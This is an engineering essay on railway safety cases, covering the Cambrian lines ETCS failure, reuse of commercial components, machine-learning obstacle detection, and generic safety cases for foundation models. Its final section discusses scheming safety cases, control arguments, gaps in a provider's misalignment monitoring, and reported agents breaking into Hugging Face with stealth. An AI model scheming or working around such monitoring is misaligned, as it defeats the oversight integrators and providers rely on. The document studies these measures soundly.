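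Ansaldo had designed the radio block centre to SIL 4, but it kept temporary speed restrictions in volatile memory, which loses its contents in a restart. GEST then had to send the restrictions again, but Ansaldo had designed GEST only to SIL 2. The ETCS specification required SIL 4 for speed information and made no exception for temporary restrictions. To compensate for GEST's lower level, Ansaldo relied on the signallers, who had to compare the GEST display with a printed list after each restart before clicking a button to return the radio block centre to service.

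This could work only if no single fault could make both GEST and the signallers' check fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that GEST fails to reload the restrictions after one restart in 1,000, and that signallers overlook the error one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both will happen in one restart in a million, or about once in 90,000 years at 11 restarts a year. If the fault that stops the reloading also makes the display look correct, as was possible in the Cambrian design, the signallers' check cannot catch the error, and trains will run without the restrictions about once in 90 years.

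The relevant part of the server software consisted of three threads, which are pieces of a program that run side by side:

- The supervision thread exchanged data with the signallers' terminal.
- The communication thread exchanged data with the radio block centre.
- The operation thread carried data between the other two in both directions and made the comparison.

When the operation thread stopped, the radio block centre received no restrictions, and the terminal received no signal that they had been lost. The terminal therefore kept showing the green flags from before the restart, and the software wrongly activated the signallers' button. Automatic checks ran every half-second, but they tested only the links to the terminal and the radio block centre, and both links were working. The only warning was an error message that would have appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where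 nobody normally worked.

The thread probably stopped because of a corrupted database entry. GEST stored each restriction in the database in two forms under the same identifier, one giving its position in kilometres and the other its distance from a balise. When the standby server took over, the operation thread looked for matching pairs. In the laboratory, a pair with different identifiers stopped the thread. RAIB could not prove that this had happened in Wales, because the data had been deleted, but no other failure the engineers tested fitted the evidence. The lessons don't depend on the exact trigger, because the design was vulnerable to anything that stopped the thread.

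Either a separate data path for the display or a monitor on the operation thread would have prevented the incident. HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, has similar interlockings from the same supplier, but they store the restrictions themselves and send them to the control screen after a restart. HS1 therefore concluded that it could not have the same failure. Its reply is included in Stewart (2020), which was written for the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR).

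### A requirement that nobody wrote down

Ansaldo's system designers knew that safety depended on the display. Their hazard log included a requirement that the displayed data always agree with the data in the radio block centre. But neither the system requirements nor the software requirements specified a separate data path for the display.

Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain developed the software from them. The system requirement that the display update continuously from the radio block centre's messages had no direct counterpart in the software requirements. RAIB thought the Spanish team probably did not know the two paths had to be separate. The validation test for the hazard log's requirement did not cover the failure of a thread, and Ansaldo could not produce a record of a theoretical analysis that did.

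### How GEST was approved

GEST began as software for the high-speed line from Madrid to Lerida. Ansaldo adapted it for the Cambrian lines and for the LGV Est Européenne, the high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg. For the Cambrian lines, Ansaldo started from the French version and argued that the changes to it were safe.

Ansaldo put this argument in the generic application safety case for the control centre system. A supporting report, which Network Rail countersigned, stated that the French product met its safety requirements and SIL 2. The report did not mention that the French design was unfinished.

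The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had seen no report of a full independent assessment of the correct French version, and it raised this as a category 1 observation, its most serious grade. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no product safety case because SNCF, the French state railway, had not required one. Ansaldo instead supplied SNCF's review of a safety document covering the whole French train control system. SNCF had raised five issues relevant to GEST in that review, and the French project had closed them all. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this as evidence of an independent assessment and closed its observation.

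Before the French system entered service, Ansaldo changed its radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory, which survives a restart. It did this because track maintenance staff on the French line enter the restrictions at a terminal away from the signallers' control centre. With volatile memory, the signallers would have had to ask those staff to check the restrictions and unlock the system after every restart.

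| | French line | Cambrian lines |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters temporary restrictions | Track maintenance staff | Signallers |
| Memory in the radio block centre | Non-volatile, after the change | Volatile |
| What happens after a restart | The restrictions are still there | GEST reloads them and signallers check the display |
| System in service | December 2013 | March 2011 |

The French date comes from Hitachi's reply to the regulator. The Welsh system thus relied on a French system that entered service more than two years later. Ansaldo could have changed the memory in Wales too, even after the system entered service, but considered this unnecessary because the signallers checked the display.

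Two other bodies could have caught the problem. The notified body did not have to examine GEST in detail, because the European specification did not cover it. Network Rail's review panel took account of the assessor's findings when deciding whether to accept the safety cases. If the assessor had left its observation open, the panel would have seen more clearly that the product case was missing and might have asked for more evidence.

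### Would a product safety case have found the fault?

RAIB concluded that a generic product safety case, or something equivalent, would probably have exposed the flaws in the software if Ansaldo had followed the process rigorously. Hitachi later told RAIB that a product case would have been impossible because GEST used a commercially available hardware and software platform. It said the safety analysis therefore went into the generic application safety case.

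Hitachi's reply is not convincing. The operation thread was part of Ansaldo's own software, not of the commercial platform. The database was a commercial product, but the GEST software had no effective protection against corrupted data from it. An analyst would not have needed to know how the database worked to ask what would happen if it returned a bad entry. Ansaldo had also claimed that GEST met SIL 2. If it had enough evidence for that claim, it could have organised the evidence into a safety case with application conditions. The claim was doubtful if the platform made such a safety case impossible.

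RAIB would have accepted an equivalent analysis in another document. But it found that Ansaldo's documents were not an adequate substitute, because they did not identify the safety integrity that GEST needed for storing and reloading restrictions.

It is less certain that a product case would have exposed the fault. The same company would have written it, probably with the same hazard analysis, which had already missed the fault. The case's assessor might also have missed it. In the talk *Investigating Software Failures* (2021), Brown, a RAIB inspector, explains that independent assessors examine samples chosen by risk and do not go deeply into design and programming. The talk also warns that commercial pressure can lead the writers of a safety case to defend the product instead of looking for its hazards.

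The fault was dangerous because of how the Welsh railway used GEST. In the final French design, a frozen display would not have removed any restrictions from the radio block centre. A product case written for France could have justified SIL 2 without addressing whether the display was independent of the upload. It would have helped in Wales only if it had included an application condition such as "Do not use the display as an independent check on the upload." The Welsh project would then have had to change the design or find another check.

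*Redefining rail systems verification and validation* (Bearfield, Van Gulijk and Thomas, 2022) makes a related criticism of certifying subsystems to a SIL. It argues that a SIL belongs to a function, such as enforcing a speed limit, and that engineers can judge that function only in the complete system. On this view, the SIL 2 label on GEST was little evidence that trains in Wales would receive their speed restrictions.

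They also argue that the change of memory in France shows that somebody could have recognised the failure mode. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since Ansaldo made the change for operational convenience and, according to RAIB, removed the danger unintentionally. Their stronger argument is that a competent reviewer who applied the EU's test for a reference system would have noticed the difference between the two railways. The 2013 regulation they rely on is later than the Cambrian design, but an assessor could have made the comparison without it. Asking who used the GEST terminal on each railway would have shown that the signallers' check was new in Wales.

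Bearfield and colleagues propose that clients review an outline safety case before awarding the contract. They think this review would very likely have revealed the lack of redundancy, but they were judging their own method in hindsight and had not yet tried it on a real project.

On balance, RAIB was right that somebody needed to assess GEST as a product and write down the limits on its use. Its view that this would "probably" have found the fault depends on the work being rigorous, and equally rigorous work on the generic application safety case might have found it too. A separate product case would have made the gap harder to overlook and preserved some of the design information that investigators later had to reconstruct.

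### What the client was supposed to do

Network Rail, the client, had reviewed the GEST safety documents and requirements but did not notice that the French design could still change, that Ansaldo had replaced the usual product case with a non-standard process, or that the requirements did not include separate data paths. Network Rail had hired people with experience of similar projects and set up review groups, but RAIB found no sign that it had asked them or the assessor to examine the GEST requirements critically. RAIB considered that Network Rail probably lacked the experience and support to do so itself.

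RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, compared such systems to collections of "black boxes". He warned that it can be hard to understand how a box might fail, particularly when a railway has bought it off the shelf or brought it in from another application.

RAIB made five recommendations. In the first, it asked Network Rail to write a mandatory procedure for its role as a client, including how to rely on commercial products and on systems that another railway had already accepted. In the second, it asked Hitachi to review its safety processes, including how it identifies differences between a generic product and its intended application. The other three covered learning from software failures, keeping data for investigations and a technical fix for the Cambrian lines.

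RAIB also reminded assessors to check that a product's earlier use was comparable to the new one, and to find out how thorough another body's review was before accepting its conclusions. Lloyd's Register Rail had relied on a review of an unfinished system.

### How the regulator closed the recommendations

The client procedure became a national standard, *Client Safety Assurance of High Integrity Software-Based Systems for Railway Applications* (2022), issued by RSSB, a not-for-profit body owned by Britain's railway companies. Stewart (2023) reported that ORR had closed the first recommendation after questioning Network Rail about how it would apply the standard and train its staff. Network Rail's licence requires it to follow the standard or an equivalent. According to Stewart, the standard collects practices that projects should already have been using, so its value depends on whether clients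 now follow them more closely.

RSSB's *New standard helps software reliability, improves safety, and saves £8.2m* credits the standard with a significant reduction in incidents involving software and estimates a net benefit of £8.2 million over five years. It gives no incident figures for the reduction.

ORR marked the second recommendation as implemented in December 2020. Hitachi's first reply was general, and ORR asked for more detail. Hitachi then said it had strengthened its cross-acceptance process by using CENELEC's guide, 50506-1, and named two later high-speed projects, in Brittany and Morocco, that had used the process. When ORR asked how Hitachi used its analysis of degraded operation to prevent future errors, Hitachi referred back to its description of its general procedures. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) recorded no concerns about the response, although the evidence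 was mainly Hitachi's account of its own processes.

ORR (2021) marked the recommendation on keeping data as implemented in May of that year. RSSB published a library of case studies, mostly from outside the railway, to share lessons from software failures.

After the incident, staff at Machynlleth at first responded to a restart by re-entering every temporary restriction by hand and sending out a test train. They later checked the automatic upload against an independent data log, and maintenance staff confirmed every day that trains were receiving the restrictions. Hitachi planned to finish the permanent fix by December 2020, but it did not enter use until May 2022. The radio block centre in Wales now keeps temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory, as the French one does.

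The planned fix reused the French product again. Hitachi proposed to manage the restrictions with version 3.1.7 of GEST, from the French line, and to keep the Welsh version, 1.9, on a separate server only for displaying information about trains. This time the French version was already in service, and the radio block centre would no longer depend on GEST to restore the restrictions after a restart.

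According to Stewart (2024), tests showed that the 2017 failure could not recur. Network Rail based its claim for the software's integrity mainly on compliance with EN 50129 and its companion standards rather than on those tests, because testing cannot guarantee that software will always work correctly. A certification body assessed this compliance, and Network Rail's own panels reviewed it.

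## Components not developed to the railway standard, including machine learning

GEST ran on a commercial platform, and many other signalling systems contain parts not designed for railways, such as monitors, network switches and operating systems. Clause 6.2 of EN 50129:2018 sets out how a project can rely on them. It applies to a pre-existing item that is complex and whose makers did not follow any edition of the standard. An item is complex if a complete and deterministic model of its functions is impossible or unavailable. A resistor is not complex in this sense, because engineers can list the ways it can fail.

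Such an item usually lacks two kinds of evidence. Its makers may have no structured record of quality and safety management, and they may not know or guarantee how it behaves when something goes wrong. Producing the missing evidence normally costs too much, but the clause names two cases where reuse can still be efficient.

The first is a complete system that performs a whole safety function and was developed to another safety standard, for example an emergency stop system developed to IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. The project traces the existing evidence and closes any gaps against EN 50129, such as missing vibration tests for trackside use. For SIL 1 to SIL 4, an independent safety assessment must confirm that this was enough.

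The second is equipment that performs only part of a safety function, typically a mass-market product. Railways often have no practical alternative. A purpose-built product could be too expensive or unobtainable, and it might contain more undiscovered mistakes because the small railway market would provide few users to find them.

### A commercial display with an independent check

A signaller might use a commercial display to see which sections of track are occupied. If a signal fails, the signaller may rely on this display before letting a train pass the signal. If the display shows an occupied section as clear, there could be a collision.

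Under clause 6.2.3, the project first needs to know at least the display's functions, interfaces, hardware and software constraints, failure rate and conditions of use. It then adds the exact display model to the system definition and puts it under configuration control.

Next, the engineers identify the dangerous failures at the display's boundary. They do not need to know what happens inside the display, which is often impossible to know for a complex product.

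| What the signaller sees | Dangerous? |
|---|---|
| A dark screen | No, because the signaller treats every section as occupied |
| An old picture that has frozen | Yes |
| An occupied section in the colour for clear | Yes |

The project must give one of three answers for each dangerous failure:

1. *The failure is not credible.* The reason may be the item's internal architecture, its physical properties or the structure of the data. For example, a commercial modem that garbles messages at random would produce a valid 32-bit check code only about once in 4.3 billion garbled messages.
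2. *The item has a complete safety demonstration for the required SIL.* This is rarely possible without the maker's design records.
3. *Something outside the item detects the failure and forces a safe state in time.*

The display needs the third answer. An independent device receives the track data over its own connection and reads back the colours on the screen every second. If the colours don't match the data, the device cuts the display's power. Because the device protects against the dangerous failures, the project has to develop it to the SIL the function requires.

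Suppose the display fails once in 50,000 hours, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Perhaps only a few of these failures leave a false picture on the screen, but the maker cannot say which components cause those few. The project must then count the full failure rate. On its own, the display would exceed even the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

With the device in place, a false picture persists only if the device has already failed unnoticed. If the device fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour and staff test it every 24 hours, the combined rate is at most about

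2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶ × 24 = 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The rate would be higher if the device took its data from the computer that drives the display, because an error in that computer could make both wrong, as one fault did on the Cambrian lines.

The project also needs a plan for changes to the product, since the manufacturer might ship new firmware or fit a different panel under the same model number. The external check makes such changes easier to handle because the safety argument depends little on the display's internal design. Engineers still have to confirm the failure rate, the interfaces and the list of dangerous failures, and to verify and validate the complete system, treating the display as a black box.

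The scope of CENELEC's 2026 edition includes display screens and power supplies among the equipment that clause 6.2 applies to, and the foreword lists no significant change to that clause.

### What the software standard says about machine learning

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that an algorithm adjusts using example data. It fits the clause's description of a complex item because nobody can fully model how it will respond to every image. But a network that a supplier trains for the current project is not pre-existing, and the supplier has to deal with EN 50716, the software standard.

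CENELEC marks artificial intelligence and machine learning "NR" (not recommended) for SIL 1 to SIL 4 in EN 50716's table of architecture techniques. It makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity. A project may still use a technique marked "NR" but must record its reasons. The assessor must accept the standard's approved combinations of techniques, none of which includes machine learning, and may accept or reject any other combination.

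Annex C.3 explains the difficulty. In ordinary development, engineers break the requirements down step by step into software components and check each component against the requirements it came from. A neural network has no component that somebody wrote to recognise pedestrians. Engineers can still develop the surrounding software to EN 50716, including the training algorithm and the platform that runs the network. Four problems remain:

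- The training data must cover enough cases that an unrepresented situation is sufficiently unlikely to occur in practice.
- Engineers cannot tell how much of the network's behaviour their tests have covered, or analyse its structure to make up for missing tests.
- A network is useful because it generalises beyond its examples, which makes it hard to confirm that it has learned the right function.
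- Small changes to an image can completely change the result, because the network relies on statistical correlations rather than causes.

In 2023 CENELEC was not confident that existing techniques, or those then under development, could solve these problems. The usual measure of test coverage does not help with the second problem. Thomas and Conrad (2025) point out in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that a single random input can run most of a network's program code, which gives high coverage but shows almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

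CENELEC circulated a draft amendment in April 2026, and the catalogue entry gives April 2027 as the publication date. The draft contains more guidance on machine learning, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements, so *not recommended* will probably remain the official position on learned safety functions for some time. According to the British standards body BSI, one aim of the amendment is to remind readers that the table of techniques concerns the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

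*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that railways do not currently use AI for functions that need a high SIL, such as detecting obstacles on the track. Most research on learned components in railway safety cases concerns obstacle detection.

### How good must obstacle detection be?

Driverless metros have run for decades, but on protected tracks where unexpected obstacles are rare. On an open railway, a driverless train needs a system to watch the track in the driver's place. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn AI as train conductor on regional railways*, the German project safe.trAIn aimed to find out how to use AI safely for such functions on regional trains. In a February presentation, safe.trAIn (2025) assumed that only machine learning could perform this task and noted that the rail sector had no safety standard for AI-based perception.

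Regulation 402/2013 offers three ways to decide what risk is acceptable, and Thomas and Conrad consider each for obstacle detection. There is no accepted code of practice, and existing metros are too different to serve as a reference system. Explicit risk estimates have produced requirements from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. safe.trAIn settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand, which means the system may miss one in a hundred dangerous obstacles.

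The human driver is another possible reference system. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, note that little published data exist on how well drivers detect obstacles, so they describe measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to the obstacle at different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. A study that Thomas and Conrad cite found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. If authorities accepted that figure as the benchmark, a machine could match it with a miss rate far above 1%.

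Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, chose a target of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour for driverless freight trains. They assumed that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs once every 12 hours. At that frequency, the system may miss only about one in 830,000, which makes their target more than 8,000 times as strict as safe.trAIn's. The rate of missed obstacles depends as much on how often obstacles occur as on how well the system detects them, so the two targets would agree if a train met a dangerous obstacle only once in 100,000 hours.

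### Six channels and two kinds of voter

Gleirscher and colleagues build their detector from modules with two channels each. One channel uses a neural network and the other, preferably, conventional image processing. If either channel reports an obstacle, the module's voter does too. The complete system has three such modules, and a final voter brakes the train as soon as their outputs differ.

Suppose that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the misses are independent. Both channels in a module miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. At one obstacle every 12 hours, a single module would have a hazard rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 1,000 times the target. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this step, which does not match its own inputs.) All three modules must miss the obstacle to cause the hazard, so the rate for the complete system is

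(1/12) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the target. The figure of 4% is in line with published error rates, but even if every channel missed 10% of obstacles, multiplying the probabilities would give 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, just inside the target.

The result depends far more on whether the modules fail independently. Suppose that one in a hundred of a module's misses has a cause that makes the other two modules miss too, such as a person in dark clothes against dark ballast. These shared misses alone would produce a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the target.

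Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for such dependence. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's result, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets are statistically related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. Fog, snow and sandstorms could blind both channels, but the researchers expect at least one channel to detect this and stop the train.

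The test is useful but cannot support the calculation by itself. Two channels might rely on different pixels and still both miss a person in dark clothes. Finding no relationship in a few thousand images also provides little evidence about joint failures that matter at a rate of one in a million. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a fail-safe design only against random hardware faults, whereas a network's misclassifications are systematic.

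### Testing for obstacles that the network cannot see

The 4% also needs evidence. Showing the network obstacle images and counting the misses could provide it, but this takes an enormous number of images when the error rate is very small. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate of 10¹³ samples for an error probability of 10⁻¹².

They propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws a collector needs to get at least one of every type of coupon. Here the types are groups of images that the network recognises as obstacles in the same way, and engineers identify the groups from the mathematics of the network. If the groups have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₗ, the expected number of draws is

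∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−*p*₁*x*)) × … × (1 − e^(−*p*ₗ*x*))] d*x*

For ten equally common groups, this gives about 29 images. The engineers then suppose there is another group that the network does not recognise, and calculate how many images they would probably need to draw to find it. If the group made up one obstacle image in 1,000, about 3,000 images would give a 95% chance of drawing at least one from it. If none appears, the engineers can be reasonably confident that no unrecognised group is that common. If the group made up one image in a million, they would need about 3 million images for the same chance.

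The draws must come at random from a database that represents the real railway. If nobody has photographed a fallen drone on the track, no number of draws will reveal that the network misses it. This is the first of the four problems in EN 50716, and a better statistical test does not solve it.

### The conditions that stay fixed

All this work restricts where and how the train may run. A longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), uses learned components only for perception. Conventional interlockings and radio block centres still make the routes safe, and conventional software decides when to brake. Engineers can assess these parts under the existing railway standards. For perception, the report uses UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products.

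They conclude that such an architecture could be certified for freight and metro trains on open railways at speeds up to 120 km/h. They set this limit because they found no reliable published failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds, and they consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for the same reason.

Germany's AutomatedTrain project limited its two prototype trains to a narrower task, so there is less to prove about the learned component. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the country's rail digitalisation programme, describes driverless shunting and stabling runs without passengers at no more than 40 km/h. The trains run under full ETCS supervision, so the obstacle detector does not have to prevent collisions with other trains.

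### A safety argument built from known weaknesses

safe.trAIn organised its argument around the ways in which machine learning can fail. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, list 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate data labels and lack of robustness. Engineers break each concern down into goals for the particular train and then into requirements that they can check. For example, lack of robustness might lead to a goal about fog and a minimum detection rate on foggy images. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies this method to a component that marks which parts of a camera image are track.

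Zeller and Schnitzer identify suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns. They dismiss one, a change in what counts as an obstacle, on the grounds that humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

- *Synthetic data:* no known method sufficiently demonstrates that differences between artificial and real images are harmless.
- *Corner cases:* engineers need a way to find the rare situations in which the network is unreliable, and the train needs to recognise situations absent from the training data.
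- *Uncertainty:* the project did not address this.
- *Data drift:* methods exist for noticing that conditions have changed since training, but the project did not apply them.

These gaps concern the unfamiliar situations in which a driverless train most needs reliable detection. The thresholds are also hard to set and require expert judgement, because the effect of one weakness on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. The project developed its driverless system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field, according to DIN's *safe train*, so its example safety case has not been tested on an operating railway.

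### Why an obstacle detector is harder to check than a display

The device that checks the commercial display already has the data that the screen should show, but no equivalent source exists for obstacles. If the network reports a clear track, a checker can confirm this only by searching the track for obstacles itself.

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes an experimental monitor that checks the railway signs a neural network recognises during shunting. The monitor can give strong confidence in those detections, but the project needs other measures for signs the network misses.

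*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024) tested two protections in simulation. A "safety shield" accepted signal detections only at known signal locations, and a separate checker had to certify each detection. Both effectively removed false detections of stop signals, but the system still missed signals, and the likelihood of a dangerous situation remained high. Using both protections gave worse results than using the shield alone, partly because the checker sometimes rejected a stop signal that the network had detected correctly.

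False alarms also limit how cautious the system can be. In the six-channel design, one false alarm in any channel can stop the train. If each channel raised a false alarm every 100 hours, the train would brake for no reason about every 17 hours. Thomas and Conrad count avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals, so a designer cannot simply make every channel more sensitive.

### Could a learned component have its own generic safety case?

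These approaches all rely on the system around the network. safe.trAIn puts the evidence about the network into the safety case for the complete system. Peleska and colleagues assess perception under a separate standard, but they need redundant channels and voters to reach their target. Thomas and Conrad estimate that good data, detailed requirements and testing might bring a learned component to the equivalent of Basic Integrity, or perhaps the first safety integrity level. Higher levels need protection built into the system architecture.

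A supplier might still want to write a generic product safety case for the network, so that each new railway did not have to repeat the tests. In it, the supplier could guarantee a 4% miss rate if the train used a certain camera and stayed below 120 km/h. But the miss rate also depends on the images. Any railway can check whether its temperatures fall within the range where the signal actuator's failure rate holds, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure whether one railway's images are sufficiently like another's.

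As a possible remedy, Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the operating conditions into many small sets and specifying and testing the network's behaviour in each. A second railway could then reuse the results for dry track in daylight and add its own tests for snow. Engineers would still have to show that the sets covered everything the train might meet.

On this evidence, a generic product safety case would suit a complete detection unit better than the network inside it. The unit would include the cameras, channels, voters and monitoring, so its supplier could make claims about how they perform together. Each railway would still have to show that its speeds, weather and likely obstacles were within the tested conditions.

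## A generic safety case for a foundation model

The supplier of an obstacle detector knows roughly how its customers will use it, but the provider of a foundation model usually does not. The same model may write software for a robot maker, summarise contracts for a law firm and answer patients' questions for a hospital. Each integrator has to decide whether its product is safe without having seen how the provider trained and tested the model.

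*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers supply component safety cases with their models. It cites the application conditions of EN 50129 as a precedent, alongside similar arrangements for industrial electronics and road vehicles. The paper's comparison with the railway concerns these conditions, but all three levels of safety case have plausible counterparts in AI.

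| Level in EN 50129 | Railway example | Counterpart in AI | Writer of the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic product | Signal actuator | One version of a foundation model | Provider |
| Generic application | Interlocking for similar stations, with its configuration process | Chatbot or agent platform for one kind of use, with a process for setting it up | Platform developer |
| Specific application | Interlocking at one station | One organisation's deployment, with its own documents, users and staff | The organisation, with the platform developer |

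The comparison is weakest at configuration. An organisation sets up a platform by writing standing instructions for the model, choosing the documents it can consult and giving it access to tools. These choices correspond to a station's layout data, but a few sentences of instructions can change almost everything the model does. Such instructions resemble the data of Britain's Solid State Interlocking, which were really a program. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that instructions, retrieved documents, tools and working practices shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from the surrounding system. If so, much of the safety argument belongs in the two application cases.

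The roles also overlap more than on the railway. Many providers run the model on their own servers and sell access to it, so they keep operating part of every customer's system after the sale. Such a provider can watch for misuse and correct a fault for everyone at once, but each customer's safety case then depends on the provider's servers and monitoring.

### A provider's case that a customer could not reuse

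Barrett and colleagues tried out the idea on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 model to write software for its robots. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for that model about scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against the people it is supposed to serve. They asked whether RobotCorp's safety case could build on this one, as a station's safety case builds on the one for a generic interlocking.

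The researchers found three obstacles. First, Google DeepMind had made its claim about the model's use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, but a customer receives the model without the people and systems that watch it. Second, the claim covered only "severe harm", which reviewers took to mean losses of more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, so the case could have been correct and still allowed losses a hundred times that limit. Third, several objections to the case remained open. For instance, the tools and memory that a customer adds might give the model abilities it lacked in the tests.

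Google DeepMind presented an inability argument, which claims that the model could not do the harm even if it tried. Such an argument would be ideal for reuse because it places almost no conditions on the customer. Barrett and colleagues say it was arguably a control argument, in which safety depends on measures around the model, here Google's oversight. In railway terms, that oversight was an application condition, but nobody had recorded it as one.

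RobotCorp therefore had to develop its own argument. The team widened the system under analysis to include the company's software development process, added controls there, and settled for a decision to invest in further controls and evidence rather than to deploy the agent. Four people worked on the exercise over 12 weeks, and they had no test results for the new controls. The exercise shows why one published case did not transfer, but not how much work a better one would have saved.

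Barrett and colleagues want providers to supply application conditions, an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, and evaluation results tied to an identified configuration. They found that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) do not currently offer customers component safety cases.

### What providers already publish

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly the law's term for foundation models, to write two sets of documents. Under Article 53, as reproduced by Better Regulation, the first set includes the testing process and the evaluation results. The provider gives it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The second set goes to integrators and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, should let them understand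 the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal obligations.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the integrators' set, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, licence, input and output formats, the technical means of integration, and information about the training and test data. The list does not include hazards, failure rates or evaluation results, so a provider could comply without telling a hospital how often the model makes up a drug dose. A railway given equivalent information about an actuator would know its voltage and connectors but would not have its fault analysis.

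More of the safety argument appears in documents written under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can use to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, broadly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The chapter covers models rather than the systems that contain them, but providers should consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model. Each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas a railway supplier has to meet tolerable hazard rates set by the duty holder.

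According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report before placing such a model on the market. The report identifies and analyses the systemic risks and describes the mitigations. The code also covers the provider's description of how the model should behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking whether this description includes every principle, priority and refusal topic that could significantly affect systemic risk. The Model Report is probably the closest European counterpart to a generic product safety case, but it is written for a regulator.

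Integrators have recently gained some leverage over providers. The AI Office's powers to enforce these obligations took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that an integrator can now complain to the Office if it considers a provider's technical documentation inadequate. Many integrators' own duties start later, in December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk AI systems and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

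Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Barrett and colleagues warn that a system card or safety case no longer proves that the people deciding on a deployment understand it, because those people work under time pressure and AI may have written the document. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began publishing something like a fault history. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company voluntarily investigates and discloses unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. It began with six reports covering the previous six months.

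Some instructions to developers already look like application conditions. OpenAI's guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if the agent seems to have misinterpreted its instructions. Coverage depends on how the integrator connects to the model. OpenAI can monitor and stop requests sent in some ways, can only send alerts about others, and does not use this system to monitor requests sent through its Chat Completions interface. An action may also finish before the review finds a problem. OpenAI therefore tells integrators to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions, and not to retry a blocked task automatically.

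| Part of a generic safety case | Nearest existing document | What an integrator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the product | AI Act documentation for integrators | An exact version to which all the evidence applies |
| Hazards and safety evidence | Model Report and system card | Evidence about the hazards of its own application |
| Application conditions | Use policies and developer guides | A hazard and a method of verification for each condition |
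| Fault history | Misalignment reports | An estimate of how often each fault occurs |

### What the proposals assume about use

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the influence of two early works on safety cases for AI, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. International reports use both to define "safety case", and the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind and Anthropic refer to this work. However, the paper finds that the resulting approaches to alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions) differ significantly from established practice in safety-critical industries.

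Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, tie every safety case to an operational context, which includes who can use the model and how, and require the case to state the limits of its validity. They expect that this context will often be a wide deployment in which many people use the system in open-ended ways.

That scope is much broader than a signal actuator's. A hospital can check a statement of scope to see whether the provider's argument covers its use, but unlike an application condition, the statement does not by itself make anyone responsible for keeping the use within that scope.

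A generic safety case would need no conditions if it proved that the model is harmless everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of a system that could not cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already noted that such arguments are easier to make for weak models than for strong ones.

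Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and awareness OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An argument that a model's aims are right, so it *would* not cause harm in any setting, would serve customers equally well, but the researchers know of no such safety case. That leaves providers with control arguments, which require work from the integrator.

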